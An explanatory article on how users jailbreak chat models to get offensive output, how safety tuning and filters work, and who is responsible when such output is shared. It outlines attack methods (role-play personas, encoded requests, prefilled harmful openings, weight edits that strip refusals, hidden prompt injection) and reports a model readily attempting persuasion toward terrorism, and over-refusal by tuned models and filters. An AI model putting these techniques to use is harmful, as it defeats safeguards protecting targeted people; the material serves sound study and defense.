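# Jailbreaking chat models for offensive output, and who is responsible when it is shared

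## Chat models, refusals and offensive output

A chat model is a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that a company has trained to answer users in conversation. Companies also train these models to respond to some requests with a refusal, which is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. These include requests for hateful, obscene or degrading text. Users still obtain such text, often with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get output that the model refuses when asked plainly. Offensive output is model output that insults, degrades or disgusts people who see it, whether or not it breaks a law. Some users keep it to themselves, while others post it where people who didn't ask for it see it.

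### Pretraining

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Its developer collects a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a stage called pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model gives high probability to each token in the collection given the tokens before it. To produce text, the model picks a next token according to its predictions, adds it to the end, and repeats.

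Nothing in that procedure trains the model to decline. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, an article on how US law might treat model output, point out that a model with only this training will generally not decline to respond. It produces the most plausible continuation of the text it is given, such as an answer to a question or the second half of an insult.

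Chat models can learn offensive language from the web pages used to pretrain them. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted three million web pages, a million from each of three collections that developers use for pretraining. They labelled as toxic 4.1 per cent of the pages from Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered, 2.1 per cent from C4 and 3.9 per cent from FineWeb, both of which are filtered. "Toxic" here covers pornography, disinformation, crime and self-harm as well as hatred. Hate and violence alone came to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, which is still a great deal of abuse in collections this large. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the sorting was automatic and, on a small test set, found only 61 per cent of the pages that human experts had marked as hateful or violent.

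Mendu and colleagues also tested how pretrained models continue such material. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages, cut each one off partway, and had six models without chat training continue the text. When the opening was already toxic, the whole passage was classified as toxic 76 per cent of the time. This slightly overstates how often the models added toxic text, because the classifier judged the opening and continuation together. A clearer measure is that about 12 per cent of passages with non-toxic openings became toxic.

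Developers filter abuse out of training data, but removing all of it can make a model worse at recognising abuse and harder to steer away from producing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a set of small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying amount from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The model with no 4chan text already scored 41 out of 100 on one standard toxicity test, and the model with 10 per cent scored about 50, so more abuse in the data did produce more abusive output. But a moderate amount of 4chan text also raised scores on a general knowledge test, and the models became steadily better at recognising toxic text as the amount grew. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activity as they generated text, the model with 10 per cent 4chan text became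 less toxic than the one with none (16 against 36 at the weakest setting). These models have about a billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system, so the 10 per cent figure should not be assumed to apply to larger models. Still, the result helps explain why a company might keep some abuse in the data and deal with it later, since a model used to moderate a forum, for example, has to recognise slurs.

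### Safety tuning

After pretraining, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests paired with good replies, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing text. Henderson and colleagues note that a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that several popular models of this kind were highly unsafe. They also found that a model from Meta's LLaMA family became substantially safer when safety examples made up only 3 per cent of the training mix, a few hundred demonstrations in all.

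Training of this sort, which comes after pretraining and teaches a model to decline certain requests, is safety tuning. Its simplest form uses the same arithmetic as ordinary instruction training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the quantity that the developer minimises, which amounts to an average over the training examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p\left(a_{i,t} \mid q_i,\, a_{i,1},\ldots,a_{i,t-1}\right)$$

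Here $N$ is the number of examples, $q_i$ is the prompt in example $i$, $a_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the reply that the developer wants, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in that reply, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token in turn. The wanted reply is a helpful answer for an ordinary prompt and a polite refusal for a toxic one, and the formula treats both alike. A refusal is therefore text that training has made likely after certain kinds of prompt, and the model has no separate rule that checks requests against a list. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, drawing on work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when refusal pairs make up about 5 per cent of the mix, a model often replies safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts. About one toxic prompt in twenty then gets an unsafe reply even when nobody has attempted a jailbreak.

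Adding more safety training does not simply fix this. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on too many safety examples starts to refuse harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) includes both competing goals in training as constraints: the probability of a refusal must be high for unsafe content and low for every safe prompt.

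Companies usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed this stage for GPT-5. Earlier models earned their reward for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. The newer method grades the reply itself, for safety ($s$) and for helpfulness ($h$), each between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

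$$r = h \cdot s$$

A clearly unsafe reply scores zero, however helpful it is, but a refusal can score well if it offers the user something useful instead. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made this kind of refusal the standard in its behaviour rules in September 2025.

The method suits a question about chemistry, which often has a harmless general answer, better than a request for a degrading joke, where the model can only propose a different joke. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a user wants new taunts to use on a gay schoolmate. In the approved reply, the model declines and offers to think up jokes that put nobody down. Yuan and colleagues report that the new training made models safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful overall, but more than half of their roughly 9,000 test prompts concerned crime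 and other wrongdoing. Hate speech was only one of several remaining topics, so the gains are weaker evidence about requests for abuse.

Both stages change which replies are likely, but unlikely replies remain possible. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) argues that a model that refuses a prompt can still give some probability to harmful replies to it.

### The other layers

Besides tuning a model, companies give it a system prompt. This is text placed before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, that tells the model how to behave in a particular product. Under OpenAI's rules, this text outranks instructions from a developer (a customer who builds an app on the model), and the developer's instructions outrank the user's. Some rules rank above all of these, and no message can switch them off.

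Filters are separate programs that check the user's prompt before the model receives it, or the model's reply before the user sees it. They miss some abuse and block some innocent text. Mendu and colleagues tested two widely available filters on 1,680 sentences, 522 of them toxic. Google's Perspective API caught 55 per cent of the toxic sentences. Meta's Llama Guard caught 81 per cent, but 44 per cent of the sentences it flagged were harmless. A company's private filters may well do better than either. Developers face the same trade-off between the two errors when they try to limit over-refusal in training.

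The last layer is aimed at the customer, whose account the company can monitor and close. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that developers who break OpenAI's policies may lose some or all of their access. A ban generally comes after the output exists, but it is one of the few tools a company has for misuse that happens later, since a model has no information about where the user will paste the paragraph it writes. OpenAI acknowledges this in its rules and relies mainly on measures outside the model to address violations that depend on how people use content after it is generated.

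In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the model as one safety layer among several and admits that its released models do not yet fully follow its published rules, partly because training cannot cover every situation. Most of these layers are absent when someone downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose internal numbers the developer has published, and runs it on their own computer. The developer's filters and account bans do not apply there, but the model still has its safety tuning.

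### Offensive, harmful and unlawful

These three words name different properties, and an output can have any one of them without the other two. People often use all three words for the same outputs, and many outputs deserve them all.

Whether a text is offensive depends on who reads it. Mendu and colleagues mention a web page that recommends head massages, which may offend readers in cultures that hold the head sacred, even though the page injures nobody and breaks no law.

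A text is harmful if it leaves someone worse off in their health, safety, livelihood or standing. Suppose a chat model writes a polite paragraph of false claims about a vaccine, and a reader skips a vaccination because of it. The paragraph insults no one and is legal to write in most places.

Whether a text is unlawful depends on the country and on what someone does with it. OpenAI's models are supposed to refuse to print the full lyrics of a song still in copyright. Reproducing a love song without permission can infringe the owner's rights, even if the song offends no one and the owner would never have earned a fee from that copy.

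Offensiveness alone has little legal significance in the United States. Henderson and colleagues match harmful outputs in a table with the US laws they might trigger. The table includes false accusations, recruitment for terrorism and advice on laundering money, but not text that is merely insulting.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids hateful content aimed at protected groups, with race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as its examples, and no user can lift that ban. It also forbids gratuitous abuse of individuals by default, but a user can ask for it. In one approved example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a "roast", and the model mocks his height and hairline. (OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in August 2026, but the main changes it lists concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.) The rules also allow the model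 to quote a line of extremist propaganda if the reply explains what is wrong with it, but treat the same line without that explanation as a violation.

### Ana, Ben and Carla

In this invented example, a disaster has killed some residents of a real town. Ana asks a chat model for a joke that degrades the victims, and the model refuses. She rewords the request until the model writes the joke, then sends it privately to Ben. Ben posts it on social media. Carla, who knows neither of them, reposts it to her followers.

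Ana is the elicitor, the person whose prompts produced the output. Ben is the publisher, the person who made it public. Ana would have been both if she had posted the joke herself. Carla is a re-sharer, a person who passed on something that someone else had already published.

Two businesses are also involved. The company trains the model or runs it as a service, though sometimes separate firms do these, as when a small developer builds a joke-writing app on a larger firm's model. The platform is the site that hosts Ben's post and Carla's repost. It had no part in producing the joke, unless the same firm owns both the site and the model.

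The targets are the people the joke degrades, namely the dead, the survivors and the bereaved families. The audience is everyone who reads it. Only Ana and Ben had read the joke before Ben posted it, but once it is posted the audience may include some of the targets.

The joke is offensive by any ordinary standard. How much harm it does depends largely on who sees it, and whether anyone has broken a law depends on where the people involved live and exactly what the joke says. Even OpenAI's own rules may not settle whether the model should have refused Ana, as it did in this case, because their list of protected groups is open-ended but doesn't mention residents of a stricken town.

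This leaves the technical question of why Ana can still get the model to write the joke when the company has trained it to refuse. There is also the moral and legal question of who is accountable for the joke, and to whom, once Ben has posted it.

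## What counts as a jailbreak

### From phones to chatbots

Jailbreaking first meant removing the limits that a manufacturer builds into a device. Owners of early iPhones did it to install apps that Apple had not approved, and hobbyists did much the same to games consoles. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, users began looking for prompts that would get round its refusals, and they called this jailbreaking too. Metz (2023) described the hobby a few months later in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Alex Albert, a computer science student, had set up a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors posted prompts and voted on how well they worked.

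Some of these users wanted nothing offensive. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. Albert used jailbreaks to get imitations of Hemingway. ChatGPT would write these without a jailbreak, but he thought the jailbroken versions were closer to Hemingway's terse style.

Jailbreaking a chat model is only loosely comparable to jailbreaking a phone. Someone who jailbreaks a phone changes its software until an update undoes the change, but a prompt doesn't change the model, so the next user gets the same refusals. The model also has no lock in the same sense, since a refusal is only a reply that training has made likely.

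### The first collection of jailbreak prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. They gathered prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites, between December 2022 and December 2023. The final version of the paper reports 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (9.3 per cent) were jailbreaks. The first version reported 666 jailbreaks among 6,387 prompts (10.4 per cent), so the proportion changed little as the collection more than doubled.

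Amateurs did most of this work. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79 per cent did so only once, though 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. One family of prompts told the model to swear in every sentence.

The researchers mostly relied on users to decide which prompts were jailbreaks, counting a prompt if its poster had tagged it as one or had put it on a site devoted to jailbreaks. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. Their agreement suggests that people can recognise a typical jailbreak, but it doesn't show that the prompts worked.

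To test that, the team took 55 of the prompts and 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out, from hate speech to legal advice. They asked six models each question five times with each prompt, and also asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 41 per cent of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak. With jailbreaks, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that yield output judged to break the rules) was 68.5 per cent, and the best prompt reached 99.8 per cent.

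These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because much of what looked like successful jailbreaking was ordinary compliance. On some topics, such as political lobbying, the jailbreaks were less effective than plain questions. In one case, GPT-3.5 would write campaign emails when asked directly but declined under a jailbreak because the character it was playing had other interests.

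### Three conditions

Published definitions agree on the outline. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, call jailbreaking a failure of invariance, meaning that the harmful intent stays the same while a change of wording moves the model away from refusing. Neither definition says much about a user who has a good reason for the new wording. A fuller definition needs three conditions:

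1. The model refuses the request when the user makes it plainly.
2. The model complies when the user rewords the request.
3. The new wording gives no legitimate reason for complying.

Refusing and complying are matters of degree, because a chat model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Let $c(x)$ be the share of the model's replies to prompt $x$ that comply. If $p$ is the plain request and $j$ is the reworded one, the first two conditions are roughly

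$$c(p) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad c(j) \gg c(p)$$

A user who sends the same plain request twenty times and gets one vile answer has found a gap in the safety tuning but hasn't jailbroken the model, because the user never reworded the request and $c(p)$ was probably about 5 per cent all along. Similarly, when GPT-3.5 already answered one of Shen and colleagues' questions reliably, adding a famous jailbreak did not make the answer a jailbroken one.

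The user also has to ask for the same thing in both prompts. If a model refuses to write a degrading joke about a town and then writes a gentle one, the user hasn't got past the refusal.

### The novelist and the historian

Suppose a novelist needs dialogue for a racist character. The model refuses when she asks only for racist abuse, but writes the scene once she explains the chapter. A historian asks for an antisemitic pamphlet in the style of the 1930s, and the model refuses. He then pastes in a real pamphlet and explains that it is for a museum catalogue, and the model translates it.

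The historian's case is easy because translating an existing document is a different task from writing new propaganda. The novelist's is harder because she wanted abusive lines from the start and got them by changing the prompt. Without the condition about reasons, she would count as a jailbreaker just for explaining why she wanted them.

An example from Han and colleagues shows what happens when a developer ignores the reasons for a request. They train models to answer a disguised request as they would answer the plain one. In their example, the plain request is for a phishing script, which a fraudster could use to trick people out of personal information. The disguised version asks for a film scene in which a scammer talks to a victim, and a model trained with their method refuses it. Refusing is right if a fraudster sent the prompt, but a screenwriter would get the same refusal. The method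 blocked about 99 per cent of jailbreaks on requests that were not used in training, even against an attacking program trained to beat it. The researchers had already classed all those requests as harmful, so the figure is little evidence of how the method treats screenwriters.

Anyone can claim to be a novelist. Ana, who wanted a joke degrading the victims of a disaster, could copy the novelist's explanation word for word. Her prompt would be a jailbreak only if the definition requires a reason to be true as well as sound legitimate. Under that definition, the same words are a jailbreak from Ana and an ordinary request from the novelist.

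It seems better to require that the reason be true, at least for deciding who deserves blame. Ana lied in her prompt to get something the model would otherwise refuse. But under this requirement, the prompt alone is not always enough to identify a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues had a similar problem when they mapped their collection by meaning and found most jailbreaks close to ordinary role-play prompts. Anthropic makes a related point about security testing, which can be legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and with whose permission.

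Even a true reason explains only some requests. A novelist may need a page of abuse from one character for a scene, but if they then ask for fifty freestanding insults about the people of a real town, the novel no longer explains the request. There is no exact line between the two kinds of request.

The kind of reason a user gives also affects how much the company is at fault. A company can sensibly let its model accept a plausible cover story, since refusing every novelist would make the product worse. It has less excuse if the model writes abuse because a user told it to play a character with no rules, since that instruction gives no reason for writing abuse.

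### "Fix this code"

The clearest public dispute over what counts as a jailbreak was about software. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon gave Anthropic's model Fable 5 some code with known security flaws. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) draws on an account by Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the findings. According to her account, the model refused to review the code for security issues but produced fixes when asked to "fix this code".

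The US government treated this as a jailbreak and imposed export controls. Anthropic then withdrew the model from all customers because it could not reliably check which of them were foreign nationals. Moussouris objected that the request was not a bypass, since people who defend software need a model to repair it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed, arguing that security holes are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. The government also had reason to worry, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use the repairs to locate flaws.

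Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model went beyond repairs and wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, although every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could do the same. As a safety margin, the company had also set its filters to block many requests it considered probably harmless, and it placed the behaviour Amazon had unlocked inside that margin. The researchers had therefore got round a refusal that Anthropic itself considered overcautious.

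This shows a weakness in the three conditions, which don't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Riedl's basketball prediction meets all three, though there was little reason to refuse it. It is still reasonable to call his prompt a jailbreak, as long as the word doesn't imply that he did something wrong.

Calling something a jailbreak also pressures the company to block it. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The company acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often.

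### Prompt injection, retraining and models that never refuse

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as Willison (2024), who popularised the second term, has complained. He defines a jailbreak as an attempt to subvert the safety measures built into a model, and a prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces both definitions.

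Someone could hide an instruction in a web page telling chatbots to insult the reader. If a student asks a chatbot to summarise the page and it insults them, the student asked for nothing offensive, and the elicitor is whoever wrote the instruction. Riedl tried something milder in 2023, when he added invented details to his own web page in white text that visitors wouldn't notice. According to Metz, Bing's chatbot later repeated one of the details as fact.

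Pillar Security points out that OWASP and MITRE, which publish widely used catalogues of security threats, both list jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. This makes some sense because both methods rely on specially written text. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how a discussion with Willison and others changed its author's mind on this. Separating the terms helps when assigning blame, because the chatbot's user elicits the output in a jailbreak but may be the victim of a prompt injection.

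Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, or edit its weights directly, until it stops refusing. Plain requests then work, so no jailbreak is needed. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that researchers had removed the refusals from models by Meta and Google in minutes, using consumer hardware. If the person who altered the model shares it, later users may never see a refusal.

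Some models rarely refuse, even without a jailbreak. Dolly, which Databricks released in 2023, answered 86 per cent of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions when they asked without a jailbreak prompt. A user who gets abusive text from such a model this way has not tricked it, though they may have chosen it because it rarely refuses.

### Dictated words

Suppose a user types an insult and tells the model to repeat it, as people did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. If the model repeats it, there is no jailbreak, because the plain request worked. If the model refuses and the user disguises the insult until the model repeats it, the disguised prompt is a jailbreak.

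Getting a model to repeat a dictated insult is an odd sort of jailbreak, however, because the user already had the words. The user gains a screenshot in which a well-known company's product appears to have come up with the insult. The user is its author in any ordinary sense, and anyone who publishes the screenshot with the dictation cropped out misleads viewers. The company's failure is smaller than if its model had invented the insult, although the company may still have wanted the model to decline.

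### When the model simply complies

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested models that leading companies had released in the previous six months. They instructed each model to persuade someone of a particular view, then gave it a message from a person who disagreed. They measured whether the model tried to persuade that person, not whether it would succeed. The views ranged from harmless ones, such as that cake is better than pie, to support for terrorism.

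On topics that almost everyone would call harmful, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time, including on mass murder and child sexual abuse. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35 per cent of cases.

Kowal and colleagues say that Gemini 3 Pro did this without jailbreaking. Their instructions told the model that it was taking part in a research study and should persuade as if its life depended on it. This wording explains some of the compliance, but the model still tried to persuade in 75 per cent of cases when they removed both statements, so there was little refusal for a jailbreak to overcome.

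A less convincing objection is that asking a model to persuade someone else to commit a crime might count as a disguised request for help with the crime, which leading models nearly always refuse when asked directly. But persuading a person to commit a crime is a different task from explaining how to carry it out, and these prompts stated the task openly.

Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade about 90 per cent of the time when set to do little reasoning before replying, and about 25 per cent when set to do a lot. The other two models stayed near zero at both settings. The test concerns persuasion, so it doesn't show how readily any of these models would write a degrading joke.

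Still, the case for holding Google responsible is fairly strong. Its competitors had shown that a company could bring the rate close to zero. Google also had a warning, because the researchers had shown it an earlier version of *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), the paper that introduced the test. After that, Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts, but Gemini 3 Pro then made more than ever. A person who asks such a model for terrorist propaganda is to blame for asking, but has not bypassed a safeguard.

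### When the prompt looks innocent

A harmless-looking prompt can produce something vile by accident, as when the models that Mendu and colleagues tested turned some harmless openings into toxic passages. Safety tuning should make such accidents rarer, but a user who encounters one has not jailbroken the model, because they never sought the output.

An innocent prompt can later become a jailbreak. Suppose a user asks for a limerick about a fishing village and, because of some quirk, the model writes abuse about the people who drowned there. The user posts the prompt on a forum, and other people copy it because they want the abuse and know that the model refuses to write it when asked openly. The wording is the same, but these users chose it to get past a refusal, whereas the first user got the abuse by accident. The forum post also changes the company's position, because the company can now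 find the fault and fix it.

### Why the label matters

When a chatbot's abusive output becomes news, as Grok's "vulgar" posts did, saying it was jailbroken is convenient for the company. It implies that a user overcame a real barrier the company had put up, which makes the output mainly the user's doing. That may be true, and someone can test it by sending the plain request many times and counting the refusals.

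The difficulty of the jailbreak also matters. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks rates them on four things: how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how little effort they take to use, and how easily people can find them. A prompt that is widely shared online and works the first time scores high on the last two, because more people can misuse it. The company also has the weakest excuse for such a prompt, since users need little skill to get past the refusal and the company could easily have found the prompt itself.

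The rest of the scale is a poor fit for offensive output. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe then, but rates zero now that every scanner detects the flaw. Ana's joke would rate zero at any time because people can write cruel jokes without a model, but the harm it does depends much more on who reads it.

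The label "jailbreak" can count against a company too. The Schneier on Security post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the bypass as a failure of a supposedly safe model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied to the government that this was at most a narrow jailbreak, that probably no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that withdrawing models on such grounds would stop almost all new releases. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that any successful jailbreak proves carelessness. But a company that makes it has accepted that some users will get past its refusals, so it cannot also say that it could not have expected this.

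## How prompts get past a refusal

Suppose a company trains a chat model not to insult the Blorps, an invented people. The model refuses when a user plainly asks for a cruel joke about them, but it can still write one, and a jailbreak makes that reply likely again. Researchers have several explanations for how this works, most of them compatible.

### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of how prompts get past a refusal, and researchers still build on them. The paper mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which are now long out of date.

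Chat models are trained to predict text well, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. One explanation for jailbreaks, called competing objectives, is that these goals can conflict. Usually they are compatible, as when a helpful reply to a question about Blorp cooking is also safe. But a user can combine a request for an insult with harmless-looking instructions that the model can't follow while refusing. Training has rewarded the model for following such instructions, so it becomes less likely to refuse.

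The researchers checked this with ablations, which change one part of a prompt to see whether that part matters. One jailbreak got GPT-4 to comply with 22 per cent of 32 harmful requests. When they altered its extra instruction so that it no longer conflicted with refusing, compliance fell to 6 per cent. Reversing the extra instructions in another jailbreak cut compliance from 25 per cent to zero. These are differences of only five and eight requests, but both are in the direction the explanation predicts.

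Wei and colleagues also found the conflict in the training method. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, the reinforcement learning stage penalised the model for moving too far from the original text predictor. Such a penalty helps keep a model's writing fluent, but it also means that training trades safety against other goals from the start. However, the researchers couldn't look inside GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence about those models was indirect.

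### Staying in role

Role-play is a common case of competing objectives. If a user asks the model to play an innkeeper who despises Blorps, the model breaks character by refusing to insult them.

Later researchers could examine this more directly because they used open-weight models. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and researchers can compare these lists across prompts. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request, with the same topic and form. In the Blorp case, the twin of a request for a joke that degrades Blorps might be a request for a joke that Blorps would enjoy.

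They averaged the model's internal activity over the harmful requests and over the harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Call the difference $r$ when users ask plainly and $\delta$ when the same requests appear inside a role-play. The researchers measured how much of the original difference survives as

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score near 1 means that the role-play left the difference about as strong as before, and a score near 0 means that almost none of it remains in its original direction. In the later layers of three models, the scores at the words of the request stayed between 0.75 and 0.80, even when the role-play had overcome the refusal. They dropped to between 0.09 and 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the model's reply. When the model still refused, the scores at those tokens were 0.26 to 0.30.

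During the role-play, the models' internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so the role-play did not work by disguising the request. But the separation was much weaker at the point where the reply began. When the researchers restored the missing activity there, refusals returned, in some settings every time. This is good evidence that the activity at that point affects refusal. However, it is not a clean signal of harm, because a related edit raised the refusal rate of one model, Gemma, on harmless requests by 87 percentage points.

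In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer a complementary explanation, that the polite assistant is itself a character. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found that the models' internal activity varied mainly with how closely the role resembled their usual assistant. Models were more likely to give harmful replies the further they were from the assistant, but the character mattered too. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

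The researchers then kept the activity of two of the models from moving too far from the assistant character. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of general ability. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character. On this view, the innkeeper prompt works partly because the company trained the assistant, not the innkeeper, to be polite about Blorps.

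### Mismatched generalisation

The other explanation from Wei and colleagues is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety tuning does, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never seen refused. If all the company's examples of Blorp insults are ordinary English sentences, the model may refuse requests written that way but comply with the same request in an unusual notation. The training to refuse barely applies to such a prompt, whereas with competing objectives it applies but is outweighed by something else.

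Researchers gave two OpenAI models harmful requests written in a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them and gave harmful answers to only 3 per cent. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34 per cent. The more capable model was less safe here because its training to refuse didn't reliably extend to the encoded requests it could understand.

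Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the study, including one that had topped the public rankings and worked on GPT-4 three times out of four. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against that format in particular. But other forms of request still got past its refusals, so training a model against one format can leave it open to the same request in another.

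### The first words of a reply

Each token of a reply depends on the tokens before it, so the opening strongly affects the rest. A reply that begins "I'm sorry, but" will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that begins with the first half of an insult will most likely complete it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. They gave 330 harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had no safety tuning, and it gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of them. When they started its replies with a short apology and the beginning of a refusal, the figure dropped to 2 per cent. The model had not been trained to refuse, but in the ordinary writing it learned from, people who start by declining rarely go on to help.

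This gives safety tuning a shortcut, because changing the first few tokens is enough to make a model look safe. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest once that token is in place. If $x$ is the request, $h_1$ the first token of the harmful reply and $h_{>1}$ everything after it, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

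Suppose safety tuning cuts the chance that a reply begins with a particular Blorp insult to 1 in 1,000, but leaves a 90 per cent chance that the model will finish the insult once it has begun. The model does well in tests because the full insult appears in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. But if something supplies the opening, the model still has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the insult.

Qi and colleagues compared tuned models with their untuned versions, token by token, and found that the two differed mostly at the start of a reply. The tuned version of Llama 2 answered none of the researchers' harmful requests when it wrote the whole reply itself, but when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful text 42 per cent of the time.

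The researchers trace this weakness to the training examples. People who write replies for training don't begin with half an insult and then decline, so the model has no examples of how to recover. Reinforcement learning doesn't fix this either, because it scores replies that the model itself writes. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. The same weakness helps explain why people can remove the refusals from an open-weight model so quickly, since further training on harmful examples changes the opening tokens most.

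Training can reduce this dependence. Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This cut the rate of harmful replies after five supplied tokens from 42 per cent to about 3 per cent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

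Later work suggests that "the first few words" is a little too narrow. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied small open-weight models whose replies had been given a compliant opening. The models' internal activity still marked the request as harmful. Strengthening that activity throughout the first half of the reply restored refusals to 42 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when it was strengthened only at the very beginning. Strengthening it in the second half had almost no effect. Kwon concludes that the opening works through the models' ordinary tendency to continue a text, not by switching off a safety mechanism.

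A model may be partway through an insult while its internal activity marks the insult as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports something close to this, based on interrupting harmful replies with the formatting marker that normally introduces the model's turn. The activity at that marker clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the replies got longer. The activity at the words of the reply separated them much less clearly.

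### Continuation heads and safety heads

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that produce these opposing pulls. It examines attention heads, small components that each carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the models studied, have hundreds of heads each. The paper uses one type of jailbreak, which exploits a model's tendency to continue text.

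To find which attention heads matter when a jailbreak gets past a refusal, researchers ran each model on a prompt it refused and on a jailbreak that worked. They then copied a single head's activity from the jailbroken run into the refused one and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Most heads made little difference, and the few that mattered were mainly in the middle and later layers.

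Next, the researchers ablated important heads, setting each one's activity to zero and running the jailbreak again. Removing some heads weakened the refusal, so the jailbreak succeeded more often, and the researchers called these safety heads. They also found heads whose removal made the jailbreak succeed less often, which they called continuation heads.

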